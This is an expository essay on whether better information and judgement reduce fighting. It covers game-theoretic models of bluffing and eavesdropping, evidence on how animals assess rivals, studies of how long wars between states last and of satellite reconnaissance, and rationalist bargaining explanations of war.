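But eavesdroppers also make winning more valuable, because a winner's next opponent is more likely to back down. Johnstone, quoted in Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, wrote that this reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource", so agents fight harder for it. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives formulas that match Johnstone's model when the agents are unrelated. For V = 1 and D = 2, the population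 settles at 50 per cent escalators, 40 per cent eavesdroppers and 10 per cent displayers. The formulas make it possible to separate the two effects.

| | No eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agent escalates | 50% | 70% |
| Fights if agents escalated regardless of opponent | 25% | 49% |
| Actual fights | 25% | 44% |
| Average payoff per meeting | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Eavesdropping prevents some fights, which by itself would cut them from 49 per cent of meetings to 44. But the extra aggression it encourages adds far more fights than it prevents, and the average payoff falls by three quarters. Baker and colleagues found that eavesdropping reduces fighting under a narrow set of conditions, when fights do little harm, agents are moderately related, and eavesdroppers are little better than chance at telling who won.

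All agents in Johnstone's model are equally strong, so observers learn about a winner's habits but not its strength. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt replied with a model in which strengths differ. Agents live in groups of three, and while two of them fight, the third watches and then challenges the loser. If the watcher also loses, it should never challenge the first winner, who must be stronger than both. Weaker winners also avoid fighting other winners. These avoided fights outweigh the added value of winning, so watching reduces aggression. The effect disappears as the agents' strengths converge, because a win is then no evidence of strength. The model fixes the order of contests and includes only agents strong enough to fight, so its results are far from general. They do suggest that the effect of watching on aggression depends on whether observers learn who is strong or only who has a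 reputation.

### Bluff

Maynard Smith and Parker examined whether bluff would spread by imagining a bluffer that looks one size larger than it is, in a population that settles contests by size. If the bluffer acts according to its real size, it never fights, because any rival it would be willing to fight sees a larger opponent and leaves. Suppose that V = 1 and D = 2, and that a third of rivals are larger, a third equal and a third smaller. The bluffer then averages a payoff of 0.67 per meeting, compared with 0.42 for an honest agent, so bluff spreads unless agents learn to detect it.

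Seeing through bluff helps an agent less than one might expect. Suppose that agents bluff to different degrees and all judge rivals by how large they look, until one arrives that can see real size. It gains when a rival looks equal but isn't, and loses when a rival looks larger or smaller but is really equal. The others settle this second kind of meeting peacefully by appearance, but the new agent knows it has an even chance and sometimes fights a rival that expects it to leave. If the two kinds of meeting are equally common, seeing real size is an advantage only when D is less than twice V. At D = 2V, the new agent fights in a quarter of all these meetings, twice as often as the others, and does no better than they do. Where injury is serious, a population can therefore keep deferring to displays of size, such as manes and crests, that its members could have learned to see through.

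More elaborate bluffing doesn't necessarily lead to more fighting, however. Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw (2024), in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, modelled contests with a display, then light physical contact, then a fight. In one version the signal was a real weapon, and in the other it only impressed opponents. Both kinds of signal, especially the weapons, grew far beyond the size that would otherwise have been best for the animal, which wasted resources. But the animals were equally willing to escalate in both versions, and the growth in signals didn't change how aggressive they were. A likely reason is that they decided by comparing themselves with their rivals, whose signals had grown too.

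Honest signals can survive even if they cost nothing to make. In a model that Enquist published in 1985, agents are strong or weak, in equal numbers, and each knows only its own strength. Before acting, both show one of two free signals. In the honest arrangement, the strong use one signal and the weak the other. A weak agent leaves when it sees the signal for strength, and agents who show the same signal fight. A weak agent that bluffs will scare off other weak agents, but a strong rival will take it for an equal and attack at once. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, restates the condition under which bluffing doesn't pay as

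V/2 < C₁ − C₀,

where C₀ is the cost of a fight between equals and C₁ is the cost to a weak agent of fighting a strong one. With V = 1, C₀ = 0.3 and C₁ = 1, an honest weak agent averages 0.1 per meeting and a bluffer averages zero. If the prize doubles, the honest agent averages 0.35 and the bluffer 0.5, and honesty collapses.

In this model, signals make everyone's strength perfectly clear, yet half of all meetings are fights, because equals find it worthwhile to fight each other. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, points out that the signals stay honest only if a bluffer cannot escape a strong opponent's attack. An agent fast enough to escape could bluff with little risk, so an improvement in speed could make everyone's signals less reliable.

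Simulations give conflicting results on whether agents would ever arrive at such honesty. In *Tough guys don't dance*, Noble used small neural networks to control agents that could see a rival's first moves towards attack or retreat, but not its strength. When strength varied continuously, about a quarter of contests still ended in a knockout after thousands of generations, no better than among agents that could not see their rivals' moves at all. Fights were relatively rare only when agents could perceive strength directly. Számadó's simulations of Enquist's game, however, readily produced both honest populations and populations with a stable share of cheats. Much depended on the costs and on the starting population, with signalling more likely to develop from a few initial strategies than from a random mixture. Better judgement is therefore most likely to help where the evidence of strength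 is hard to fake.

### The price of information

Judging a rival takes time and effort that an agent could spend fighting. *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap, 2014) models weak and strong agents that choose how much effort to put into judging a rival. Each further unit of effort reduces the remaining errors by the same proportion. If half the population is weak, an agent that makes no effort misjudges 50 rivals in 100. If each unit of effort halves the errors, the first prevents 25 mistakes, the second about 12 more, and the third about 6.

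Whether assessing an opponent is worthwhile depends on how much an agent loses by doing so compared with what it would lose in a fight, and on whether the agent is weak or strong. When losses from fighting are large relative to the prize, weak agents avoid fights anyway, and strong agents benefit from information because it lets them avoid fighting each other. When those losses are small, strong agents fight regardless, and weak agents benefit because they can avoid the strong. Between these conditions is a range in which weak agents always leave and strong agents always fight. Better information wouldn't change what any agent does there, so none will accept a loss to get it.

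That last result may depend on how the model tests for stability. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap let a newcomer differ from the population in only one part of its strategy. If half the agents are weak and each fighter loses 1 by fighting, the range covers prizes worth between 1 and 2. For a prize worth 1.5, two strong agents who fight each lose 0.25 on average. A strong agent would do better by checking its rival's strength and backing away from other strong agents, if the loss from checking were small enough, but the test excludes this newcomer because it changes two parts of its strategy at once. When the loss from checking is very small, checking might therefore prevent more fights than the model implies.

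An agent that assesses its rival can also reveal information about itself. In a pushing match, for example, each side feels how strong the other is. A strong agent benefits when its rival judges it correctly, since a weak rival will then leave, but a weak agent benefits when its rival misjudges it. If fights do fairly little harm, weak agents may do better to learn less about their rivals so that they reveal less about themselves. The agents that most need to avoid a fight might then not use a new ability to assess rivals.

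### Likely losers who attack first

Either agent can start a fight, and the one that expects to lose may do so. Just and Sun, in *Simulating the Evolution of Contest Escalation*, modelled a display that turns into a fight as soon as either contestant attacks. In a fight, the winner gains V, the loser loses K, and both lose a further L. Fighting is better than leaving if the chance of winning is above (K + L)/(V + K). With V = 10, K = 2 and L = 1, the threshold is 25 per cent. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of winning expects to gain 1.8 from a fight and nothing from leaving.

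The stronger agent in such a contest has a reason to wait, because the weaker one may wrongly conclude that its chances are hopeless and leave. The weaker agent gains nothing by waiting, because agents in the model make only small errors and the stronger one never mistakes its own position for a hopeless one. Continuing to display would leave the weaker agent slightly worse off, so it attacks.

Just and Sun simulated populations of 3,000 agents over 100,000 mating seasons. When the agents sometimes misjudged their chances, the likely loser started more than 75 per cent of fights. When they judged perfectly, it started about half. Accurate judgement changed who attacked first, but both contestants still preferred fighting to leaving. These results come from two sets of costs and prizes, and exploratory runs with other values did not always follow the same pattern.

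Some animals behave in roughly this way, though perhaps for another reason. In *A High Aggression Strategy for Smaller Males* (Svensson, Lehtonen and Wong, 2012), smaller male desert gobies attacked intruders placed near their nests sooner and more fiercely than larger males did. They did so whatever the intruder's size, which suggests that small gobies are simply more aggressive and do not first assess their chances against a particular rival.

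## Do animals and states settle fights by comparing strength?

In virtually every species biologists studied, unequal rivals fought briefly and near-equals fought for longer. Mutual assessment, in which animals compare their strength with a rival's, predicts this pattern, but animals that ignored their rivals completely would produce it too. For decades, biologists took the pattern as confirmation that animals compare strengths. *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, by Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood in Scientific American, describes how researchers came to see the ability to judge a rival as universal among animals.

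### Why brief fights between unequals prove little

In a hypothetical group of fishing crews, each crew can keep up a blockade for between 0 and 100 days, with every limit equally common. Each crew considers only its own supplies, so a blockade between two crews ends when the weaker one runs out. If their limits differ by 80 days, the weaker crew's limit must be between 0 and 20 days, and the blockade lasts 10 days on average. If the limits differ by 10 days, the weaker crew's limit can be anything up to 90 days, and the average is 45. Blockades therefore get shorter on average as the gap grows, even though no crew knows anything about its rival.

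Phil Taylor and Elwood demonstrated this in 2003 with a simulated population of self-assessing animals. They proposed a better test, which relates the length of contests to the loser's strength and the winner's strength separately. In the blockade example, length correlates at −0.5 with the gap, 1 with the loser's limit and 0.5 with the winner's. The last figure is positive only because the winner always has the higher limit, so a crew that loses after 70 days must have lost to one that could last longer.

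Now suppose that the crews do compare limits, and that a blockade lasts 100 days minus the gap between their limits. The blockade's length then has a correlation of 0.5 with the loser's limit and −0.5 with the winner's. A stronger winner now shortens the blockade, because the weaker crew can see how strong its opponent is.

The table shows what should happen to the length of a contest as each quantity increases.

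| How a contestant decides to quit | Gap in strength | Loser's strength | Winner's strength | Strength of both, if evenly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, no injuries | Shorter | Longer | No change, or slightly longer | Longer |
| Self-assessment, with injuries | Shorter | Longer | Shorter | Longer |
| Mutual assessment | Shorter | Longer | Shorter | No change |

The middle row is the test's remaining weakness, as Briffa and Elwood pointed out. Suppose that a crew always gives up after losing 60 nets. A rival that cuts 10 nets a day wins in six days, and one that cuts 20 a day wins in three. The stronger rival ends the quarrel sooner, even though the loser only counts its own lost nets. Biologists call this cumulative assessment. So when strong winners finish quickly, the losers may have judged their rivals' strength well, or they may just have taken damage faster.

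Evenly matched pairs can help show whether animals compare strengths. If they do, two large rivals should fight no longer than two small ones, since the gap between them is no bigger. But this assumes that animals can detect the same gap equally well at any size. Reichert and Quinn (2017), in *Cognition in contests*, note that animals find it harder to tell two large quantities apart than two small ones with the same difference. If errors grow in proportion to size, the rough rule for the length of a fight implies that rivals twice as large with the same gap would need four times as many bouts. Large, nearly equal rivals might then fight for longer even if they were comparing strengths.

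Another way around the problem is to study contests that consist only of displays. *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate* does this, on the grounds that displays without contact do too little harm for accumulated losses to explain why an animal leaves.

The new test soon overturned some old conclusions. Male stalk-eyed flies have eyes at the ends of long stalks, and an early study concluded that rivals settled contests by comparing these stalks. Researchers who reanalysed the same data found that the loser's size affected how long a contest lasted, but the winner's did not. Males of one orb-weaving spider species stretch out their long front legs during a fight as if to compare them, but the winner's size did not affect how long their contests lasted either.

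### What fighting animals respond to

The largest attempt to find a common rule is *All by myself?*, a meta-analysis by Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019). It gathered 174 correlations between contest length and traits linked to fighting ability, from studies of 36 species. When researchers had paired rivals at random, contests were longer if the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect. In evenly matched pairs, contests were longer if both animals were stronger. Both results favour self-assessment, and they were much the same in species that fight with physical contact and species that fight without it.

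They also found that animals escalated less when the gap in strength was large, though this varied more between studies. Like the old evidence on contest length, this pattern could reflect either comparison or self-assessment, because a self-assessing animal that gives up early will often leave before the dangerous phase begins. However, Pinto and colleagues found that in most species, the animals' behaviour during contests was inconsistent with at least one assumption of the self-assessment models.

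In a later meta-analysis, *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) examined whether animals compare strengths when fighting is especially harmful. They expected animals to do so, because a weak animal that always fights to its limit will accumulate injuries over its life. They kept only traits that predicted who won and added newer studies, which gave them 80 results from 36 species. In 22 of these species, rivals use weapons such as claws or horns on each other.

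The result was the opposite of the prediction. In species that fight with weapons, contests were longer when the loser was stronger, and the winner's strength made no consistent difference. The other 14 species showed no consistent pattern. Five seemed to use self-assessment, five seemed to use mutual assessment, and four fitted neither. An average across species can hide this variety, so some species may still assess their rivals even though winner strength had no overall effect in these studies.

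One possible reason animals with dangerous weapons pay so little attention to their opponents is that they cannot judge a rival while grappling with it. Another is that those with bigger weapons may also be better at withstanding them, as in fiddler crabs, where males with a stronger grip also have a tougher claw. Massote and colleagues favour an explanation based on the value of the prize. In some fig wasps, males that lose rarely reproduce, and males often fight to the death with enlarged jaws. Male damselflies, which have no weapons, can look for another territory if they lose. The fig wasps resemble the animals in Grafen's desperado effect. If Massote and colleagues are right, the value of the prize shaped both the weapons and the rule for quitting.

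This suggests that many animals either cannot judge a rival's strength or have no use for the information. The prediction that accurate judges settle sooner doesn't apply to those animals, so their behavior doesn't contradict it.

Giant Australian cuttlefish do seem to settle fights by comparing strength. Schnell, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Giant Australian cuttlefish use mutual-assessment to resolve male-male contests*, staged fights between males in a laboratory. Larger males usually won, and how long males persisted depended on the difference in size rather than on the size of either male alone. In a simple endurance contest, winners and losers should match each other's behaviour, but these males didn't. They also found no link between the outcome, the length of the contest and how fast it escalated, which counts against the idea that males give up because of accumulated damage.

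The researchers also introduced a female and timed how long each male took to resume the contest. Large males resumed sooner, and males facing large opponents took longer. This is unusually good evidence that males compare themselves with their rivals, because it shows how each male responded to its rival's size without inferring this from the length of the whole fight.

Some animals compare strengths only at certain stages or in certain roles. Mangrove killifish display before they fight, and the smaller fish is more likely to back down during the display if its opponent is much larger. Once a fight begins, they seem to learn nothing more about each other. When hermit crabs fight over a shell, the defender responds to how vigorously the attacker strikes, while the attacker learns little or nothing about the defender. In *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa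 (2019) argue against giving each species a single label. They place mutual assessment at the midpoint of a range that runs from attending only to oneself to attending only to the opponent. An individual may move along this range as it gains experience, or even within one contest.

If animals compare strengths before escalating, the fights that still escalate are mostly between near-equals, who have little left to compare. A researcher who timed only those fights in killifish would conclude that the fish can't judge each other's strength.

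### Pigs with a little experience

An experiment with pigs shows that the rule can change as animals grow up. Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017) studied 316 pigs that had grown up with their own litters, in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*. At 10 weeks old, each pig met a stranger in an empty arena. At 12 weeks, just over half the pigs joined groups containing four strangers. The next day, these pigs had an average of 124 skin wounds from fighting, compared with 7 for the others. At 13 weeks, every pig faced another stranger with a similar history. Some pairs differed in weight by less than 5 per cent and others by more than 20 per cent.

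The table gives the percentage of contests that produced a clear winner without a fight.

| Age and experience | Similar weight | Different weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks, no contests with strangers | 37% | 39% |
| 13 weeks, one earlier contest | 56% | 73% |
| 13 weeks, one earlier contest and group fighting | 45% | 74% |

At 13 weeks, the pigs behaved as though they could tell when they were outmatched. With both groups combined at that age, pairs of different weight settled 74 per cent of contests without fighting, compared with 50 per cent for pairs of similar weight. At 10 weeks, a large difference in weight did almost nothing to prevent fights.

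In the winner-loser test, the results depended on the pigs' experience. Pigs with only one earlier contest fitted mutual assessment in the period before any fight. That period was longer when the loser was heavier and shorter when the winner was heavier. Inexperienced pigs and those that had been through the group fighting fitted self-assessment. Camerlink and colleagues suggest that gathering information may have been too risky among several aggressive strangers, and that pigs from those groups had learned to rely on themselves.

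Yet the pigs from the group fights settled unequal contests without fighting just as often as the pigs that seemed to compare weights. Either they were responding to their rivals in a way the test missed, or they had another reason to avoid fighting. The experiment cannot separate the effects of experience and age, because all the pigs were three weeks older in their second contest. Even so, it suggests that the length of a contest does not fully measure how well animals judge each other.

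### Does comparing strengths take intelligence?

If comparing strengths is mentally demanding, intelligent animals should do it more often. Arnott and Elwood see tentative support for this. Sea anemones have only a simple nerve network and seem to use self-assessment, while cuttlefish have much more sophisticated senses and brains. But these animals differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much, and biologists have run few of the necessary experiments on mammals.

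In *Assessments of fighting ability need not be cognitively complex*, Fawcett and Mowles (2013) dispute the premise that assessing fighting ability takes complex cognition. They argue that very simple mechanisms can make an animal sensitive to its own ability, its opponent's, or both. The particle-like contestants of Haluts and colleagues, for example, just retreat from more imposing rivals. If Fawcett and Mowles are right, an animal that ignores its rival's ability doesn't necessarily lack the intelligence to assess it. They also doubt that correlations can do much to distinguish forms of assessment, a criticism that applies to both the winner-loser test and the method it replaced.

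Reichert and Quinn argue that cognitive performance is often an important part of fighting ability, but they say evidence linking the two is scarce. Most studies show only that animals gather and use information, without measuring how well each individual does it. Researchers therefore don't know whether the cleverer animals within a species win more contests or end them sooner.

Learning can help an animal in a contest without making it better at judging which side is stronger. Blue gouramis, a kind of fish, can learn to anticipate a rival's approach, and sticklebacks can learn that a threat display makes an opponent flee. Either skill might help an animal win, and an animal that expects to win has less reason to leave. Animals can also use intelligence to avoid contests. Some hermit crabs recognise an opponent that has beaten them and keep away from it, and low-ranking chimpanzees prefer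 to look for food where a dominant chimpanzee didn't see anyone put it.

Reichert and Quinn suggest training animals to choose between two amounts of food, then checking whether they settle contests more quickly and accurately. This would test fairly directly whether better judgement shortens fights, if skill at comparing food carries over to comparing rivals. The nearest existing result is from Arnott's work with pigs, where piglets that mixed with another litter before weaning later had shorter contests with strangers. Early mixing may have improved their judgement, but it could also have made them less afraid of unfamiliar pigs.

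### How long wars last

In laboratory tests, people can accurately judge a man's strength after a brief look at a photograph, and they form the judgement in less than a twentieth of a second. A state's strength is much harder to judge because it depends on soldiers, factories, money and organisation. Even the state's own leaders may not know it accurately.

Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War?*, applied the winner-loser test to wars between states. He used data on wars and national resources from the Correlates of War Project, covering 1823 to 2003, and included only the 44 wars between two individual states that had a clear winner. For each state he took five measures of power from the year it entered the war. The main one was a composite index of national capability, which combines population, military spending, military personnel, energy use, and iron and steel production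 into a share of the world total. The others were military personnel, energy use, total population and urban population.

He first checked whether the five measures were related to winning. All were, so each is a reasonable counterpart to fighting ability in animals. He then tested whether they predicted how long wars lasted. In the table, a larger F means the data show a clearer relationship, and P is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no relationship. Researchers usually treat a P below 0.05 as statistically significant.

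| Measure of power | Stronger winner | Stronger loser | Larger relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | Longer (F = 6.6, P = 0.015) | Longer (F = 5.9, P = 0.02) | Perhaps shorter (F = 3.2, P = 0.08) |
| Military personnel | Longer (F = 9.0, P = 0.005) | Longer (F = 4.9, P = 0.03) | No clear effect (F = 2.1, P = 0.15) |
| Total population | Longer (F = 7.5, P = 0.01) | Perhaps longer (F = 3.87, P = 0.06) | Perhaps shorter (F = 3.8, P = 0.06) |
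| Urban population | No clear effect (F = 1.78, P = 0.2) | Perhaps longer (F = 3.5, P = 0.08) | Perhaps shorter (F = 3.67, P = 0.064) |
| Energy use | No clear effect (F = 0.05, P = 0.8) | No clear effect (F = 1.3, P = 0.3) | Longer (F = 4.69, P = 0.04) |

Mutual assessment predicts that wars will be shorter when the winner is stronger. None of the five measures shows this, and three show the opposite. Briffa concludes that losing states don't decide to give up by comparing their military power with the enemy's, and that some form of attrition is more likely. The problem of injuries doesn't undermine that conclusion here. Accumulated damage can make a loser that assesses only itself seem to have judged its opponent's strength, but it can't easily explain why stronger winners take longer to win.

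Energy use is the exception, since wars lasted longer when the winner had a larger advantage in energy use. Briffa discounts this result partly because he considers energy use the weakest predictor of victory, but in his own figures it was the second strongest of the five, after urban population.

The wars do not fit self-assessment neatly either, because it predicts that the loser's strength will matter most, but the winner's strength had the clearer effect. Briffa suggests that losers fight to the limit of their endurance and that winners carry on longer than they need to, perhaps to discourage a future attack or to get better terms. The evidence for this is thin, because the effects of the winner's and loser's strength are almost equally clear on the composite index, and Briffa did not test whether the difference between them could be due to chance.

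The main result also calls for caution because it rests on only 44 wars over 180 years, and the five measures overlap too much to count as five separate confirmations. Briffa tested the winner's power, the loser's power and the difference between them in separate models because they were correlated. If powerful states tend to fight each other, a war with a strong winner will usually have a strong loser too, and the winner's apparent effect may partly be the loser's. Large states may also fight longer wars for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as more distant fronts or larger reserves.

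His choice of wars may matter as well. He left out coalition wars, including both world wars, and stalemates, which are likely to include some of the most evenly matched wars. Mutual assessment predicts that evenly matched wars last longest, so leaving some out could make mutual assessment harder to detect.

The index of power is also crude. It counts people and steel but not training, leadership, terrain or the share of an army that a state can get to the battlefield. Strength also doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of soldiers. An army with twice as many soldiers is twice as strong if it keeps the extra ones in reserve, but it can be four times as strong if they can all fight at once, so that each enemy faces several opponents. Biologists also have trouble measuring fighting ability. In *Victory goes to the best fighter*, a study of mangrove crabs, Chen and Ng suggest that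 some puzzling results may come from using the wrong trait to represent it. In sea anemones, both body size and weapon size affect who wins, but only weapon size affects how long the contest lasts.

The largest limitation is that the data begin once a war has started. Suppose 100 weak states get into disputes with strong ones, and 90 see they are outmatched and give way. The other ten go to war because they misjudge their chances or care too much about the prize to concede. A study of those ten wars might find no sign that states compare strengths, even though comparing strengths settled the other 90 disputes. Briffa's result is evidence about when states stop fighting, but little evidence about how many wars good judgement prevents.

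States do seem to respond to some information about their enemies. Briffa cites Langlois and Langlois (2009), who found that the share of a state's population serving in the military influenced its opponent's decision to give up. This share has little to do with how powerful the state is, but it reveals how much the state is willing to bear. Leaders may therefore pay more attention to an enemy's resolve than to its strength.

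States could also learn about each other from battles, and some theorists see war partly as a way for states to find out who is stronger. Briffa's measures of power all date from the start of each war, so they cannot show whether losing a battle changed a government's mind. He notes that negotiations before the end of a war are comparatively rare, which gives states fewer chances to use what they learn to reach a settlement.

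### Watching rivals from space

Testing whether better information prevents wars requires looking at disputes that might have become wars but did not. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) did this for reconnaissance satellites by counting high-casualty militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. A pair was significantly less likely to have such a dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did.

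Satellites, unlike most spying, work even when the target knows about them. A government can arrest a spy or repair a hacked computer once it discovers them, so secret information is most useful for a sudden attack. But a government can't easily hide an army from a satellite. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke argue that this discourages surprise attacks, because the attacker knows its victim is watching. Both sides also worry less about being surprised, so they have less reason to strike first. Early and Gartzke expect an advantage that everyone can see and nobody can quickly remove to lead to concessions more often than war.

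Cold War history is broadly consistent with this. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) reports that American and Soviet satellites provided unprecedented amounts of information and ended the intelligence shortage of the conflict's early years.

However, the states with satellites were mostly rich and technologically advanced, and several had nuclear weapons, any of which could have discouraged attacks. Early and Gartzke controlled for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, and the relationship remained. This makes the finding more credible, but some other difference between states with and without satellites could still explain it.

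Even if satellites do prevent serious disputes, they may not do so by helping states compare strengths. Early and Gartzke's explanation depends mainly on states seeing an attack coming, which is closer to foresight than to judging who would win.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed the limits of satellite surveillance. In early 2022, while Russian troops were gathering at the border, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could no longer take Ukraine by surprise with a conventional invasion. They thought President Vladimir Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force he would need without surprise. They also warned that satellites could show what a state was doing but not why, and that Western analysts remained unsure of Putin's motives. Russia invaded that February, after people around the world had watched it prepare.

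Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that rivals can see each other's forces clearly and still fight, though one war doesn't refute a statistical tendency. Gartzke and Early, writing after the invasion, pointed out that Ukrainian soldiers could use such information to prepare their defences and counter Russian moves. Better observation can therefore help a defender fight. If the defender is the weaker side, this narrows the gap in strength and may make the war longer.

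## Why do well-informed rivals still fight?

Rivals who know how a war would probably end could agree on a similar result without fighting. This makes war between rational opponents hard to explain, even when one of them expects to gain from it. Political scientists now treat war as a failure of bargaining, a view that Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, trace to the mid-1990s. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops leaders from making a deal that would leave both sides better off than war would. Ignorance about the rival is one of his answers, but two sides that know everything about each other can also go to war because neither can trust the other to keep a deal.

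### A deal that beats fighting

Unlike the animals in the Hawk-Dove game, which could take the prize or leave it, states can usually divide what they want. Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

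Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning, and a and b are the costs of war to A and B, then A's share x must satisfy

p − a < x < p + b.

The width of the range is a + b, whatever p is. If A became much stronger and its chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would move to between 0.8 and 1. B would have to accept less, but there would be just as much room for a deal. In this model, a capability gap is therefore no obstacle to peace as long as both sides know how large it is.

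Weapons that make war less harmful to the side using them do narrow the range, much as they encouraged fighting in the Hawk-Dove game. A bigger prize also narrows it, because Fearon measures costs relative to what is at stake. If the territory doubled in value and the damage stayed the same, each side's cost would fall to 0.05 and the range would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.65.

The model assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes seem indivisible, such as a throne that two princes want. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because rivals can pay each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the real problem with indivisible prizes is trust, because drawing lots only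 works if the loser won't go to war anyway.

### Rivals who disagree about the odds

Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A won't accept less than 0.7 of the territory, and B won't give up more than 0.6, so no split satisfies both.

The range disappears when the two estimates differ by more than the total cost of war, here 0.2. Leaders therefore don't need perfect judgement to avoid war. If each side moved its estimate 0.1 closer to the other's, any share for A between 0.6 and 0.7 would again be acceptable to both.

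Whether greater intelligence would bring the estimates together depends on why they differ. Wars are complicated, and two governments with the same facts may reach different conclusions because one or both reason badly. Better reasoning should reduce this kind of disagreement. But perfectly rational governments could still disagree if one had private information about its own strength or resolve.

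Fearon suspects that bad reasoning may be a more important source of disagreement about military strength than secrets are. If secrets were the main source, leaders should become less confident of victory when an opponent refuses to back down, because the refusal suggests that the opponent knows something they don't. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way, although they often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. If he is right, more capable decision-makers could avoid some wars without learning any new secrets.

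Telling each other their secrets may not help governments avoid a war. Both would gain from avoiding it, but each would gain even more if the other overestimated it. Suppose government B announces how hard it will fight, and government A demands less when B sounds tougher. B would then sound as tough as possible whether it was weak or strong, and A would learn nothing. Fearon shows that in his model, unless A chooses at random between demands, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same. Being a better liar doesn't help B, since A ignores everything it says. Being better at detecting lies could help both governments, because A could then believe an honest warning.

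In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A rival may believe a signal of determination, such as mobilising troops, if a less determined government would be unwilling to send it. Often that government would be unwilling because the signal creates a real risk of war. A government that tries to show a rival that it has misjudged it can therefore cause the war it was trying to prevent.

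Better information on one side can even create a disagreement. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" means 0.9, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.4, and no deal could satisfy both unless their combined losses from war exceeded 0.4 of the value of the stakes. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own recently reformed army. But it couldn't easily correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it.

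Some governments create private information by testing their own strength in secret. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, model a state that can pay to learn its own strength before its rival makes a final offer. When learning is very expensive, neither side knows the state's strength, so they agree about the odds of winning and make a deal. When learning is cheap, the state always knows its strength, and the rival allows for this in its offer. War is most likely when the cost is moderate, partly because the rival can't tell whether the state has learned anything. Making learning cheaper can therefore raise the risk of war before lowering it.

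This seems to conflict with McNamara and Houston's result that animals fight less when they know their own strength. The results differ because ignorant rivals in the Hawk-Dove game can't strike a deal and often fight, whereas two equally ignorant sides in the bargaining model can settle because they have the same estimate of the odds.

### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

If both sides are rational, each should wonder why the other is willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, neither gains or loses anything.

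A naive player agrees to play with a 4, 5 or 6, since these numbers beat an average roll. But Alice should realise that Bob won't play with a low number. If Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice's 4 can at best tie and her 5 is as likely to lose as to win, so only a 6 is worth the fee. Bob can work this out too, and if both play only with a 6, they are certain to tie and lose the fee. Two naive players both agree to play in 25 per cent of games, two players who think one step further do so in 3 per cent, and players who follow the reasoning to the end never play.

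Fey and Ramsay prove that the same reasoning rules out war between two optimistic states if war requires both to choose it and either can always get a negotiated settlement instead. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore unwelcome information. It can fail if the leaders' initial beliefs differ for reasons other than the information they have.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reply that a state can't normally force peace on an opponent that prefers war. In their model, one side makes a final offer to the other, B. Suppose B has a 0.7 chance of winning a war if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and only B knows which it is. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so a strong B accepts a share of 0.6 or more, and a weak B accepts 0.2 or more.

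Offering B 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves A with 0.4. Offering 0.2 leaves A with 0.8 if B is weak, but a strong B fights, and A's expected payoff from the war is 0.2. If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 0.5 on average, so A makes it despite the even chance of war. A offers 0.6 only if it thinks the chance that B is strong is more than two thirds.

In this model, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic, meaning that A thinks B is probably weak and B knows it is strong. Even a perfectly rational A takes the risk. A spy's report on whether B is strong would help, but only if it were accurate enough. The table adds such a report to the example.

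| How often the spy is right | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 50% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% |

Raising the spy's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent doesn't change the risk of war, because a report that B is strong still isn't convincing enough to make A give up its gamble. The risk drops sharply when accuracy rises just above two thirds. An experiment that improved agents' judgement a little could therefore miss an effect that a larger improvement would show. These figures also assume that B can't deceive the spy, although B has a strong incentive to look strong.

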